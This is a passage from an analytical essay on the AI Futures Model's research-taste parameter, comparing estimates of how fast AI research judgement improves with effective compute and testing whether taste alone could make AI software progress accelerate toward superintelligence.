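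The corrected result was still well below 4. The commenter thought 4 was within a reasonable margin of error, while Davidson conceded he might have given too much weight to capability improvements.

The commenter was right about a fully automated company, and 2.5 is still a reasonable answer to Kokotajlo and Lifland's question about a human one. The AI Futures Model should use neither number for taste, because both include coding skill, which is already part of the model's experiment throughput. For taste alone, the figures are 3.25 for the automated company and its square root, 1.8, for the human one.

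### Whose taste counts

The AI Futures Model treats a company's research taste as the average of its researchers' taste, with AI replacing each researcher whose taste it exceeds. On the lognormal scale, an all-human staff averages 1.09, barely above the median of 1. Moving from there to a staff made up entirely of top researchers multiplies taste by 3.4. But if a real company is already halfway between all-median and all-top, as Kokotajlo and Lifland judged, its taste starts at about 1.9, and the same move multiplies taste by only about 1.9.

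These estimates differ because a plain average weights every researcher equally. The three best researchers at a company of 1,000 contribute about 1% of its average taste, but if they set the research directions for everyone, their judgement affects far more than 1% of the experiments.

Suppose these leaders in effect choose half of the company's experiments and other staff choose the rest. The table shows how the company's taste changes as AI improves, if the AI replaces a leader only when it is better than that leader.

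| Stage | Plain average | Leaders choose half |
|---|---|---|
| Human staff only | 1.09 | 2.4 |
| AI one standard deviation above the median | 1.59 | 2.6 |
| AI equal to the best researcher | 3.7 | 3.7 |

If the company's taste is calculated as a plain average, AI one standard deviation above the median raises it by 46%, and AI at the level of the best researcher multiplies it by 3.4. If the leaders choose half of the experiments, the same improvements in AI raise the company's taste by about 10% and multiply it by 1.5, respectively. A plain average therefore exaggerates how much AI judgement speeds up research before it matches the judgement of the people in charge.

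The objection matters much less once AI has better research taste than every human. The company's taste is then the AI's taste, and each further standard deviation multiplies it by 1.53 under either rule. The choice of rule could therefore noticeably change a forecast of when a Superhuman AI Researcher arrives, but it would not change the test for a taste-only singularity.

The AI Futures Project has acknowledged the problem and intended to replace the average with another formula, but did not do so in time. A more faithful version would have to track how much experiment compute each person or AI controls. The model also leaves out the possibility that people and AI make better choices together than either would alone.

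### An experiment on choosing experiments

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), a team based mainly at Meta, tested the value of judgement directly in *AI Research Preference Models*. They gave an AI agent 20 machine-learning tasks from research papers. The agent had 24 hours on one GPU, a chip used for training AI, to write code that trained a model and produced predictions. At each step, it usually modified its best solution so far, ran the new version and recorded the score.

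At each step, Foster and colleagues had the agent write 15 candidate solutions but run only one in full. They varied how the agent picked that one and ran each task 10 times. The baseline was a random choice. In one version, a language model read the candidates' plans and code, along with the scores of earlier solutions, and picked a winner through a knockout tournament. In another, an agent first ran pilot experiments lasting up to five minutes, except when the step was only fixing a bug.

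The language model Qwen3.6-27B both wrote and judged the candidates, so any improvement came from adding a step of judgement rather than from using a smarter model.

On the benchmark's scale, 0 is the worst result among the agents it covers and 1 is the best published result when the benchmark came out. Foster and colleagues also estimated a ceiling by running all 15 candidates, keeping the highest scorer and counting only its computing time.

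| How the agent picked | Average score | Hours to reach 0.684 |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.684 | 24 |
| By reading plans, code and past scores | 0.711 | 14.9 |
| With short pilot experiments | 0.729 | 15.5 |
| Perfectly, by the score the agent could see | 0.748 | not reported |
| Perfectly, by the hidden test score | 0.759 | not reported |

Reading alone closed about 42% of the gap between random picks and the 0.748 ceiling, and pilots closed about 70%. Both methods reached the random picker's final score about 1.6 times as fast as the random picker did. The reading version's time excludes the roughly 40 minutes its language model spent on judging in a full run, but including them lowers the final score only from 0.711 to 0.708.

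The statistical evidence is modest. A run with either method had about a 59% chance of beating a run with random picks on the same task, and the 95% confidence intervals start at 50.7% for reading and 50.2% for pilots. All the main results come from one agent, one language model and one benchmark.

A further test used pairs of candidates from earlier runs on other tasks. The judge had to pick the one that led to the better result later in the search, so chance accuracy was 50%. Leading language models that only read the candidates were right 65% to 67% of the time. An agent that ran pilot experiments was right 79% of the time after five minutes, 83% after half an hour and 84% after four hours. Most of the gain came in the first five minutes, but the agent used compute to get it. Taste and experiment compute therefore partly overlapped in this test, although the AI Futures Model counts them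 as separate inputs.

The 1.6-fold saving is in the right units, because taste is meant to measure how much less experimentation a project needs for the same progress. It shows that judgement has value even when the ideas come from the same source and the hardware is fixed. But for several reasons, it does not mean that top researchers are only 1.6 times as good as median ones.

Picking at random is a much lower baseline than a median researcher, who already rejects many bad ideas. The method it is compared with, a fairly small language model judging its own proposals, does not represent a top researcher. The saving also depends on the target score. The pilots took so much time early in a run that the agent running them improved slowly, so a lower target would have made that method look worse.

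The agent could only choose among the 15 candidates it had, whereas a researcher with excellent taste might reject them all and propose another. The essay *You can't skip exploration* distinguishes exploration quality, which is choosing more informative experiments, from modelling efficiency, which is drawing more general lessons from each result. The AI Futures Model counts both as taste, along with setting research directions, but Foster and colleagues changed only one step in choosing experiments.

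For the same reason, 0.759 is not an upper limit on what taste could achieve. The agent's candidates at a given step were often variations on one earlier solution, so the best of them may not be much better than the others. The perfect picker also took whichever candidate scored highest immediately, whereas a good researcher sometimes pursues an idea that starts badly because it has more room to improve.

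### Far above the best human

The forecasts depend most on the part of the scale above the best human researchers. The AI Futures Model has a milestone called the Superintelligent AI Researcher, whose lead over the best human researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one. That puts it about nine standard deviations above the median. Its taste would be 3.7 × 3.7 × 3.7, or roughly 50 times the median researcher's.

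Davidson and Houlden extrapolate in similar units, describing a software intelligence explosion that ends with AI researchers whose lead over the top expert is about three times the top expert's lead over a median one. Such researchers would be at almost 190 times the median on the AI Futures Model's scale.

Nobody has observed a researcher anywhere near 50 times as good as the median. Even if all eight billion people alive were AI researchers and their taste followed the model's curve, we would expect the best to be about 6.3 standard deviations above the median, with a taste of about 14. The next table compares two lognormal scales with one on which taste rises in equal steps.

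| Standard deviations above the median | Lognormal, 3.7 at the top | Lognormal, 4.35 at the top | Equal steps, 3.7 at the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 3.1 | 3.7 | 4.35 | 3.7 |
| 6 | 13 | 17 | 6 |
| 9 | 45 | 71 | 9 |

Among people, the three scales differ so little that a survey of 12 could easily miss the difference. At nine standard deviations, the lognormal values are five to eight times the value with equal steps. The model extrapolates the pattern among humans, although it bends the curve down as taste approaches a ceiling.

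Kokotajlo and Lifland give some reasons to expect large gains above the human range. They see no sign that the benefits of better judgement shrink sharply towards the top, and they think it would be a strange coincidence if the best living researcher were also close to the best possible one. This is a good argument that taste can exceed the best human's, but it is little help in estimating how much another standard deviation is worth.

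Davidson found some merit in an argument that the gains could be even larger than the lognormal scale implies. An AI that becomes the world's most capable researcher may easily find many ideas that no one before it could. The best human researcher should already have this advantage to some extent, so Davidson suggested comparing the very best person with the tenth best, and guessed that such comparisons would raise the estimate. In a company of 1,000, the lognormal scale implies that the best researcher is about 1.5 times as good as the tenth best, so a clearly larger gap would be evidence against that scale.

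Another reason for caution is that a better judge can't get more out of a set of ideas than the best of them offers. An earlier simulation by Lifland treated taste as the number of random experiments a team could compare before running the most promising one. If the median researcher picks at random and a better one always finds the best of n ideas, then how much n has to grow to achieve a given gain depends on how common outstanding ideas are.

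If the value of ideas follows an exponential distribution, in which very good ideas are rare, picking the best of 22 ideas gives 3.7 times the average value, and getting 50 times the average would require picking the best of about 3 × 10²¹. If values follow a power law with an exponent of 2, in which a few ideas are worth far more than the rest, the best of 17 gives 3.7 times the average and the best of about 3,200 gives 50 times. A 50-fold gain is therefore plausible in a field with rare, enormous breakthroughs, but close to impossible in one where most good ideas have similar value, unless the AI also invents better ideas or learns more from each result.

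Foster and colleagues found that the best candidate's lead over the average grows as the agent writes more candidates. Measuring how fast that lead grows over hundreds or thousands of candidates would help show which distribution is closer to the truth.

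## Estimating how fast AI research judgement improves

On the AI Futures Model's scale, each standard deviation of research taste multiplies the value of an experiment by about 1.53. To calculate the taste exponent, m, modellers also need to know how many standard deviations AI gains as effective compute grows. They can estimate this indirectly by working out how much effective compute AI needed to go from an ordinary person's level to the best person's in skills it has already mastered, and assuming that taste will improve at the same pace. This gives a usable number, but it is based on other skills. Modellers can also test the research judgement of successive AI systems directly, but so far no such test has produced a rate.

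### Turning a rate into m

Forecasters often express the rate per tenfold increase in effective compute. Tenfold is log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 doublings, and one standard deviation of taste is log₂ 1.53 ≈ 0.61 doublings, so

m ≈ (standard deviations per tenfold increase) × 0.61 ÷ 3.32

If taste improves by one standard deviation for each tenfold increase in effective compute, m is 0.18 and taste doubles when effective compute grows roughly 45-fold. If it improves by two standard deviations, m is 0.37 and doubling takes less than sevenfold growth.

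### What other skills suggest

Ryan Greenblatt made a simple version of the indirect estimate in Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* Greenblatt guesses that a company with ten times the effective compute could run three times as many copies of its AI at 1.25 times the speed, with each copy about 1.2 standard deviations better at a given profession. Greenblatt describes the 1.2 figure as "maybe a bit above 1 SD with huge error bars".

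Part of the evidence is exam results. On the LSAT, the American law school entrance exam, GPT-4 scored 1.2 standard deviations higher than GPT-3.5, measured against the distribution of human scores. The difference was 1.4 on the verbal section of the GRE, which graduate schools use, 1.0 on its quantitative section, and 0.5 on the SAT. Greenblatt thinks GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times the effective compute of GPT-3.5 and concludes that a tenfold increase is worth about one standard deviation. Strictly, one standard deviation for 10 to 30 times the compute is 0.7 to 1 per tenfold increase.

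OpenAI's reasoning models point to a similar figure. On Codeforces, a programming contest site, and the AIME, a mathematics contest, o1 was about one standard deviation better than o1-preview, and o3 was about one standard deviation better than o1. OpenAI said that o3 used ten times as much compute as o1, and Greenblatt finds a similar ratio plausible between o1 and o1-preview.

Other comparisons give much higher rates. AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself the board game Go, gained perhaps two to four standard deviations per tenfold increase, though the figure might be closer to one if the program could not search ahead during play. The correlation between brain size and IQ in people suggests two to six.

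| Evidence | Standard deviations per tenfold increase | m |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams | 0.7–1 | 0.12–0.18 |
| OpenAI's reasoning models in contests | about 1 | 0.18 |
| Greenblatt's overall guess | 1.2 | 0.22 |
| AlphaGo Zero | 2–4 | 0.37–0.73 |
| Human brain size and IQ | 2–6 | 0.37–1.1 |

The two highest estimates, from Go and brain size, are the least reliable. Greenblatt estimated the Go figure by eye from the progress of a single training run, but the right comparison is between separate runs, each designed for its own compute budget. Brain size is at best a loose analogy for training compute. That leaves a rate of around one, which comes from exams and contests with known answers, none of which involve deciding which experiment to run.

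The units also don't match, because the AI Futures Model uses standard deviations among the researchers at an AI company, while exam results come from a much broader population. AI researchers probably vary less in ability than people who take the SAT. If their abilities are half as spread out, a gain of one standard deviation among test-takers is a gain of two among researchers, so Greenblatt's 1.2 becomes 2.4 and m rises from 0.22 to 0.44. Greenblatt acknowledges the mismatch but doubts that it matters much compared with the other sources of error. It could still matter a lot for a forecast that depends on a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 in m.

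The choice of skills could also bias the estimate. We can only measure how long AI takes to cross the human range in a skill after it has done so. So far, those skills tend to be ones with plenty of practice material and quick, automatic scoring, and research direction has neither. An average of only completed crossings will overstate how fast AI improves at skills that are harder for it.

### Steady gains above the human range

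Estimating m as a single number also assumes that AI keeps gaining standard deviations at the same pace after it passes the best human. It is hard to say what that would mean. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines an AI's position by its percentile among an endless supply of imaginary researchers like the company's own, as if from parallel Earths, and converts that percentile into standard deviations above the median. At nine standard deviations, the AI would be better than all but about one in 10¹⁹ of these researchers.

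Greenblatt considered another pattern, in which each tenfold increase in effective compute improves an AI's rank by a factor of 20. An AI that starts as the best of 1,000 researchers would become the best of 20,000, a gain of 0.8 standard deviations, which corresponds to an m of about 0.15. But the same improvement in rank adds fewer standard deviations further up the bell curve. At nine standard deviations, it adds only about a third of a standard deviation, and m falls to 0.06.

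Greenblatt thinks the rank pattern may be more accurate close to the level of the best humans, where AI has often taken longer to advance than a steady gain in standard deviations would predict. Greenblatt thinks the pattern is too pessimistic about AI far above that level. The best Go program anyone could build today might have between a thousand and 100 million times the effective compute needed to beat the human champion. With a thousand times that compute, the rank pattern implies that the program is only as good as the best player from 8,000 Earths. Greenblatt expects that it would easily beat the best player from a billion Earths.

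Go shows that a skill can keep improving far beyond the human range, but it is an unusually favourable case. A Go program can play itself millions of times and find out almost immediately who won each game, while an AI researcher can't run millions of large training experiments.

### Timing the crossing correctly

Once AI has improved from the level of a median researcher to that of a top researcher, modellers will be able to calculate the rate of improvement from research itself instead of estimating it from other skills. Greenblatt illustrates the method with a gap of about three standard deviations between an AI company's median employee and its best few researchers. If AI crosses that gap in two years while effective compute grows 15-fold a year, it gains about 1.3 standard deviations per tenfold increase in compute, which gives an m of 0.23.

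However, AI will probably be speeding up research by then. Suppose it crosses the gap in one calendar year, but progress that year is three times as fast as normal. The crossing then took three years' worth of normal progress, so the correct figures are 0.85 standard deviations per tenfold increase in effective compute and an m of 0.16. A modeller who assumes only the usual 15-fold growth in effective compute for that year will get 2.6 and 0.47 instead. This mistake counts the acceleration twice, because the model already includes the effect of AI's help when it calculates how fast effective compute grows.

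### The taste slope in the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project followed the same general method, looking at how quickly AI had moved through the human range on various metrics. It used the results to set a parameter called the taste slope, which had a median of 2.1 in December 2025.

The units of this slope are easy to get wrong. One reader's summary, posted under *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, describes the slope of 2.1 as the gain per doubling of effective compute, which would make m about 1.3. If 2.1 is the gain per tenfold increase, m would be 0.38. The group's own calculation of how doubling times change when only taste improves uses an m of 0.248, which matches neither figure. Dividing 0.248 by 0.183, the unrounded value of m for one standard deviation, gives about 1.35 standard deviations per tenfold increase.

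A slope of 2.1 fits this figure if its unit is a period in which effective compute grows about 36-fold. The most natural interpretation is a year of progress at some reference pace, although 36-fold is faster than Greenblatt's 15-fold. For a new model, 1.35 per tenfold increase in effective compute, or 0.248 itself, is therefore a better starting point. Treating 2.1 as the gain per tenfold increase would make m about 55% too high.

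In August 2026, P-Zero Research's unpublished evaluation also led Lifland to raise his median slope from 2.1 to 2.3. Kokotajlo kept his slope at 3. A third member of the group, who was setting parameters for the first time, chose 2.69. The next table combines these slopes with each person's estimate of a top researcher's taste, assuming the slope's unit has not changed since December.

| Forecaster | Taste slope | Taste at the 99.9th percentile | m |
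|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland, December 2025 | 2.1 | 3.7 | 0.25 |
| Lifland, August 2026 | 2.3 | 4 | 0.29 |
| Third member | 2.69 | 4.35 | 0.36 |
| Kokotajlo | 3 | 4 | 0.38 |

These values lie on both sides of 0.315, the β that the group used with its December median, so colleagues who share a model and most of their evidence can still disagree about whether better taste alone would make progress accelerate. The AI Futures Model gives a lower chance of a fast takeoff than the *AI 2027* model did, and the group attributes most of that difference to slower improvement in taste.

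### Testing research judgement directly

Anthropic took 129 moments from its researchers' sessions with Claude Code, its coding agent, between January and March 2026. In each session, the researcher was working on an open-ended problem, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing, and made a choice that sent the work off course for a while. Anthropic showed various Claude models only the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the model's next step or the researcher's was better. Opus 4.5, Anthropic's best model in November 2025, won 51% of the time. Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

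Anthropic deliberately chose moments when its researchers' decisions had room for improvement, so the 51% does not mean that Opus 4.5 had matched them. The rise to 64% is more informative, since both models faced the same moments. But with 129 moments, each percentage has a margin of error of eight or nine points. The judge was also a Claude model and may have preferred the kind of suggestion newer Claude models make.

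Converting this 13-point gain into a value of m requires knowing how often a top researcher's next step would beat a median researcher's. The conversion here assumes that the quality of each person's or model's suggestions follows a bell curve around its own average. If the top researcher would win 90% of the time, the gain from 51% to 64% equals about 0.8 standard deviations of researcher ability. If the top researcher would win only 65% of the time, because nobody can reliably tell which step will work, the same gain equals about 2.7 standard deviations. With effective compute growing 15-fold a year, m would be 0.3 in the first case and 1.0 in the second.

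Anthropic did not report such a comparison between people, so the result is compatible with very different forecasts. Both values of m are probably too high, because the AI Futures Project estimates that Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-run trend for Anthropic's models, which suggests that effective compute grew by more than five months' worth between the two models.

Anthropic has also let Claude agents run an entire research project on whether a weaker AI can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score was the share they closed of the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in around a week. The agents closed 97%, using 800 cumulative hours and about $18,000 of compute.

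The agents designed every experiment themselves, although people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules. The method the agents found did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models. The research is impressive, but it is weak evidence about how good the agents' taste was. They spent far more hours on the problem than two people could in a week, so they could have won by running more experiments, even if they chose each one less well.

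### Agreement with experienced researchers

A harder test is whether AI can tell which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this on proposals for AI safety research. Because it can take years to find out whether an idea in this field was any good, the paper used experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers.

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, many of them in response to questions that Baig and colleagues had derived from real proposals by people. For each question, four researchers scored the proposals from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues estimated that the researchers agreed only 53% of the time before the discussion. After the discussion, agreement rose to 68% among preferences they held with strong confidence. To get a benchmark with clearer answers, Baig and colleagues then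 kept only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points. This left 92 pairs and raised the estimated agreement to 77%.

The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers on 60% of the pairs. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance, and each score had a margin of error of about ten points, which is too wide to rank the models or measure progress between generations. The gap between Fable 5 and people is easier to believe, since even the top of Fable 5's range is below the human figure of 77%.

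The human agreement figure of 77% also needs careful interpretation. Baig and colleagues compared each benchmark preference with scores from the two researchers in the other discussion pair, drawing one researcher's score at random for each proposal. The two scores could therefore come from different people, one of whom might mark more generously. A model that sees both proposals side by side has an easier task than two people who each see one. When Baig and colleagues counted only pairs of proposals that another researcher had scored in full, agreement was 83%, but this covered only 50 of the 92 pairs.

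Some of the models' difficulty may come from how they interpret the task. When two proposals answered the same question, models seemed to focus too much on how closely each answered it and too little on whether the research was worthwhile. On 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 was right 69% of the time. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the remaining gap.

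### Citations and experimental results

Citations are an easier measure to use because nobody has to read and score the work. In a small, early-stage test, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 read the core ideas of 38 papers on training language models by reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success). The models compared the papers in pairs, and the results were used to rank them. This ranking was then checked against how quickly each paper gained citations over its first 15 months. All three models did badly, even when the prompt told them more about what to look for.

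Longer summaries of the methods, which Sonnet 4.5 wrote for 25 of the papers, did not help much either. Gemini 2.5 Pro did much better with the full introduction and methods section, with a correlation of 0.525, but those sections often discuss the results. No people took the test, so the low scores do not show that AI is worse than human researchers at spotting influential papers. Perhaps nobody could spot them from a description of the core idea.

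Models have done better when an experiment determines the correct answer, as in Foster and colleagues' test with pairs of machine-learning solutions. Another reader, commenting on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, cited three papers on AI and research ideas, including *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*. The reader interpreted them as showing that models from about a year earlier, with suitable fine-tuning or supporting software, already had roughly the taste of a PhD student at a top institution, at least in machine learning.

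P-Zero Research's preliminary results put Claude Opus 5 level with expert humans on tasks whose answers P-Zero can check, according to the third forecaster at the AI Futures Project. The forecaster took this as evidence that full automation of coding is closer too, reasoning that if human-level taste is near, human-level coding should not be far off.

| Test | What counts as correct | AI | People |
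|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's research detours | A Claude judge with hindsight | 64% wins | 36% wins, on choices that went badly |
| Foster and colleagues' pairs | Later experimental scores | 65–67% by reading | Not tested |
| Baig and colleagues' proposals | Experienced researchers' preferences | 60% | 77% |
| Citation test | Speed of gaining citations | Poor | Not tested |
| P-Zero Research's tasks | Checkable answers | Level with experts | Level with AI |

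### Why the tests disagree

The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because Opus 5 performed about as well as experts on P-Zero's tasks but close to chance on TASTE, and both evaluations date from the same summer.

In the online discussion of *TASTE*, one of its authors distinguished between taste in research that is easy to verify and taste in research that is hard to verify. The author expects the first kind to improve quickly by default, because developers can build tests of it around clear metrics and then train models to do well on them. Models get much less practice at judging proposals whose value is a matter of opinion.

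If that is right, there may be no single taste slope. In AI research, the slope would be steep for decisions with measurable results, such as which change to a training method will lower a model's error rate, and shallower for decisions about which problems to work on. Much of the research that raises software efficiency has measurable results, so P-Zero's tasks are probably a better guide to m than the safety proposals in TASTE. But a company also has to choose directions that may take months to produce results, and people might still have to make that choice even if a model excels at the measurable decisions. Progress would then depend partly on a skill that improves more slowly.

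Measuring taste by agreement with experts also can't detect judgement better than the experts' own. Suppose the researchers prefer the better proposal 80% of the time. An AI that always recognised the better proposal would score 80%, while one that copied the researchers' choices, mistakes included, could score 100%. Such a benchmark can show whether AI is approaching human taste, but it can't measure improvement beyond the human level, the range that matters most for a software intelligence explosion.

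A paper can gain citations because its authors are famous, because it came out at the right moment, or because its method is easy to use. Only the last reason has much to do with how far the research advanced the field. Experimental outcomes are closest to taste as defined in the AI Futures Model, since they show whether a choice led to progress. But they favour ideas whose results come soon enough to be recorded.

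Most of these tests also measure AI at a single date, whereas m depends on how fast AI improves. Kokotajlo noted in December 2025 that, with his settings, AI would reach the taste of a median AI company researcher in about May 2030. If Opus 5 was already level with experts in 2026, either AI started from a higher level than he assumed, its taste has improved faster than he assumed, or P-Zero's tasks make it look better than it is. Only faster improvement would raise m. A higher starting point would bring forward the date of a Superhuman AI Researcher without changing m.

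A test that could settle the rate would need tasks with real outcomes, several generations of models with known effective compute, and human researchers whose standing among their colleagues is known. The human scores would show how many points equal one standard deviation, and the models' scores would then show how many standard deviations they gain per tenfold increase in effective compute. Repeating the test with judgement measured by the experiment compute it saves, as Foster and colleagues did, would avoid the need for standard deviations.

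### Whether taste rises with effective compute at all

Both methods model an AI's taste as increasing with its effective compute. Oliver Sourbut, commenting on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, argued that this is a misunderstanding of taste. Sourbut describes taste as a learned sense of which experiments will be informative, which people and AI systems can get only by running experiments or reading about them.

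Research judgement also goes out of date. A researcher who knows from experience which tricks help small models may find that they stop working at a hundred times the size. Each advance takes the field further from the conditions in which its researchers developed their intuitions, and eventually they are back to trial and error. An AI that reads every textbook and interviews every expert gets a large one-time boost, but it still has to keep learning as the field moves. Sourbut doesn't expect longer thinking to make up for missing experience either, because the benefits of more thinking fall off sharply until new results come in.

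Sourbut's account can be written as an equation, with T for taste, X for experiment throughput and g for the growth rate of software efficiency:

dT/dt = a × X − d × g × T

The first term is what researchers learn, with a as the amount of taste they gain from each experiment. The second is what they lose as the field advances, with d as the speed at which taste goes stale. Under the law of motion, g equals X × T × S^(−β). Suppose also that better AI learns more from each experiment, so that a is proportional to S^k. The two equations then have a solution in which taste grows as a power of software efficiency:

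T ∝ S^((β+k)/2)

With hardware fixed, the exponent is m. It depends on β because each doubling of software takes more experiments than the last, and researchers learn from all of them. The exponent doesn't depend on X because extra experiments speed up both the improvement in taste and the progress of the field, and the two effects cancel.

More surprisingly, d does not appear either. If taste goes stale faster, researchers have less of it at any given level of software, but it still grows by the same percentage with each doubling. k matters most. If AI never gets better at learning from experiments, k is 0, and with β at 0.315, m is only 0.16. To reach the AI Futures Project's 0.248, AI has to learn about 13% more from each experiment every time software efficiency doubles. For m to exceed β, k must also exceed β.

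So Sourbut's claim that taste comes from experience is more damaging than the claim that it goes stale. The equation is only one way to express the argument, and staleness could do more harm if a sudden change of method made most earlier experience useless. But the equation does suggest that modellers should measure how efficiently AI learns from research results. Sourbut suspects that research improves this efficiency and effective compute at different rates, partly because gains in effective compute are easier to verify.

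The AI Futures Model partly answers this question through another assumption. Lifland explains that it implicitly treats progress in data as proportional to progress in algorithms, which in effect assumes that AI will have enough new experience to learn from. He suspects this is slightly too optimistic, especially if AI-written data turns out to be a poor substitute for real data.

AI also has advantages over people in developing taste. A human researcher sees the details of perhaps a few hundred experiments a year and passes on only a fraction of the lessons. A company could train its next model on the records of every experiment that all its copies have run, including the failures that nobody publishes. If human researchers have been learning from only a small part of the available evidence, AI could improve its taste for some time without running more experiments than they do. This gain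 would end once AI had made full use of the records, and k would then matter again.

Researchers could check how quickly taste becomes outdated by testing a model's predictions on experiments from the first month after its training data ends, and again on experiments from a year later. If accuracy barely drops, the model's performance depends more on general skill at judging research than on familiarity with recent work, and it is reasonable to tie taste to effective compute. A steep drop would favour Sourbut's account.

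## Combining the two rates into a test for acceleration

Lifland's median settings for the AI Futures Model, which the AI Futures Project published in December 2025, were β = 0.315 and m = 0.248. With these values, each doubling of software efficiency raises AI's research taste by about 19% and the effort needed for the next gain by about 24%, so better taste alone does not quite keep up. How much this shortfall matters depends on what else is growing at the time and how certain the two values are.

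### The three stages of the model

The model uses the same equations throughout, but the group describes its simulations in three stages because different things limit research in each.

In the first stage, AI takes over coding. The forecaster has to decide how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. In the December version, the group did this by extrapolating METR's measurements of time horizon, the length of coding task that AI can complete reliably, measured by how long a skilled person would take. Kokotajlo judged that AI could replace a company's coders once it could handle tasks that would take a person three years, while Lifland set the bar at more than a century. As AI approaches that threshold, the share of coding tasks it can do follows an S-shaped curve, and the extra coding labour raises experiment throughput.

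METR objects that the model is far too sensitive to time horizon. Changing a single setting, which controls whether each doubling of the horizon comes more easily than the last, can move the model's predicted date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. In August 2026, the group began to rely mainly on a different measure, how much AI speeds up a company's coders.

The second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher. People still choose many of the experiments, and AI replaces each researcher whose taste it exceeds. The stage is short if AI already has good taste at the start. In 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder would also be a superhuman researcher, partly because people are bad at guessing which skills will be hard for machines.

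In the third stage, research no longer needs people and continues until AI nears the limits of intelligence. The last milestone is artificial superintelligence (ASI), which the group defines as AI that, at virtually all cognitive tasks, leads the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional. The conversion from skill at AI research to skill at everything else is very rough. In some simulations, going from a Superhuman AI Researcher to ASI takes months. In others, the feedback loop dies out, and ASI doesn't arrive until more compute is available.

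### The taste-only test

In AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about *AI 2027*, Lifland explains why the group tests taste separately from coding. A project that can write any code instantly still has a limited number of chips to run it on, and is no better at choosing what to run. He recalls that in the model, unlimited coding labour speeds up research by at most roughly 15-fold. Better taste raises the value of every experiment the chips can run, so its benefits take much longer to reach a limit. If there is a very fast software intelligence explosion, the group expects most of it to come from taste.

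Suppose, then, that AI does all the research and the project gets no more chips and no more coding labour. Experiment throughput stays constant, so research effort changes only with taste. Training compute stays constant too, so effective compute rises in proportion to software efficiency, and taste doubles m times for each doubling of S:

RE ∝ S^m

In the law of motion, m therefore takes the place of ε, the exponent for how strongly effort responds to better software:

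growth rate of S ∝ S^(m−β)

Progress accelerates when m is greater than β, which is the taste-only singularity.

### From the exponents to doubling times

The group reports the result of the test as b, the time AI R&D uplift takes to double divided by the time the previous doubling took. If b is below 1, the doublings get shorter.

With coding and compute fixed, uplift rises in proportion to taste, and so to S^m, where S is software efficiency. Doubling uplift therefore requires S to rise by a factor of 2^(1/m). With m at 0.248, that is about 16-fold, or four doublings.

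The time S takes to rise by any fixed factor is inversely proportional to its growth rate. Since the growth rate is proportional to S^(m−β), the time is proportional to S^(β−m).

When the next doubling of uplift begins, S is 2^(1/m) times as high as when the last one began. The next doubling therefore takes (2^(1/m))^(β−m) times as long, which simplifies to

b = 2^(β/m − 1)

The model's documentation uses the same definition and formula. For the median case, it gives 2^(0.315/0.248 − 1), or 1.21, which it rounds to each doubling taking 20% longer than the last.

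The 20% is how much longer each doubling of uplift takes than the one before. Each doubling of software efficiency takes 2^(β−m) times as long as the one before, which is only 1.05 times with the same settings. Both ratios cross 1 at the same point, so either can be used to tell whether progress accelerates. But applying the 20% to each doubling of software efficiency would greatly exaggerate the slowdown, because each doubling of uplift requires about four doublings of software efficiency.

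Rearranging the formula gives β/m = 1 + log₂ b. If b is 1.2, β is about 1.26 times m. For *AI 2027*, the group gives a b of 0.7, so β is about 0.49 times m.

The value of 0.7 for b is a round number. The *AI 2027* takeoff model had no m and used a single parameter, r, in place of m/β. It set r to 2.77 in one place and 1.56 in another, which give a b of 0.78 and 0.64 respectively. An r of 2 gives 0.71.

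The table shows five successive doublings of uplift, if the first takes a year.

| Doubling of uplift | b = 1.2 (AI Futures Model, median) | b = 0.7 (*AI 2027*) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2nd | 14.4 | 8.4 |
| 3rd | 17.3 | 5.9 |
| 4th | 20.7 | 4.1 |
| 5th | 24.9 | 2.9 |
| All five | 89 | 33 |

Uplift rises 32-fold in both columns, over nearly seven and a half years in one and under three in the other. The difference is small at first. Someone inside the company would see the second doubling arrive after 14 months or after 8, and a single slow or lucky year could obscure that gap. By the fifth doubling, the faster pace is more than eight times the slower one.

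With b at 0.7, all the doublings after the fifth would together take another seven months, and the formula gives infinite uplift at month 40. That is impossible, but the calculation of b ignores the full model's limits on how good software and taste can get. With m at 0.248, a 32-fold rise in taste needs roughly a million-fold rise in software efficiency, so the last rows of the table assume that software efficiency can still improve that much.

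The formula also can't give a value of b below 0.5. Even if ideas never became harder to find (β = 0), doubling the uplift would only double the speed of research, so the next doubling would take half as long. The group counts this as a limitation of the model, but it rules out little in practice, since with b at 0.5 the whole infinite series of doublings takes just twice as long as the first.

### What the simulations give

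The figure of 1.2 comes from setting every parameter to its median. The group also ran simulations that drew the parameters from the ranges Lifland considered plausible. In 38% of the simulations, b was below 1, meaning taste alone would make progress accelerate. In 17%, b was below 0.7, which is at least as aggressive as *AI 2027*.

These percentages imply a very wide range for β/m. If the ratio is lognormal and centred on the median case, one standard deviation must be a factor of between 2 and 3. The median ratio is only 27% above the threshold, so Lifland's settings put the best guess just on the slow side, but the evidence does not determine the ratio to within a factor of two. It would be a mistake to read the 38% as "probably no singularity" or as a measured frequency.

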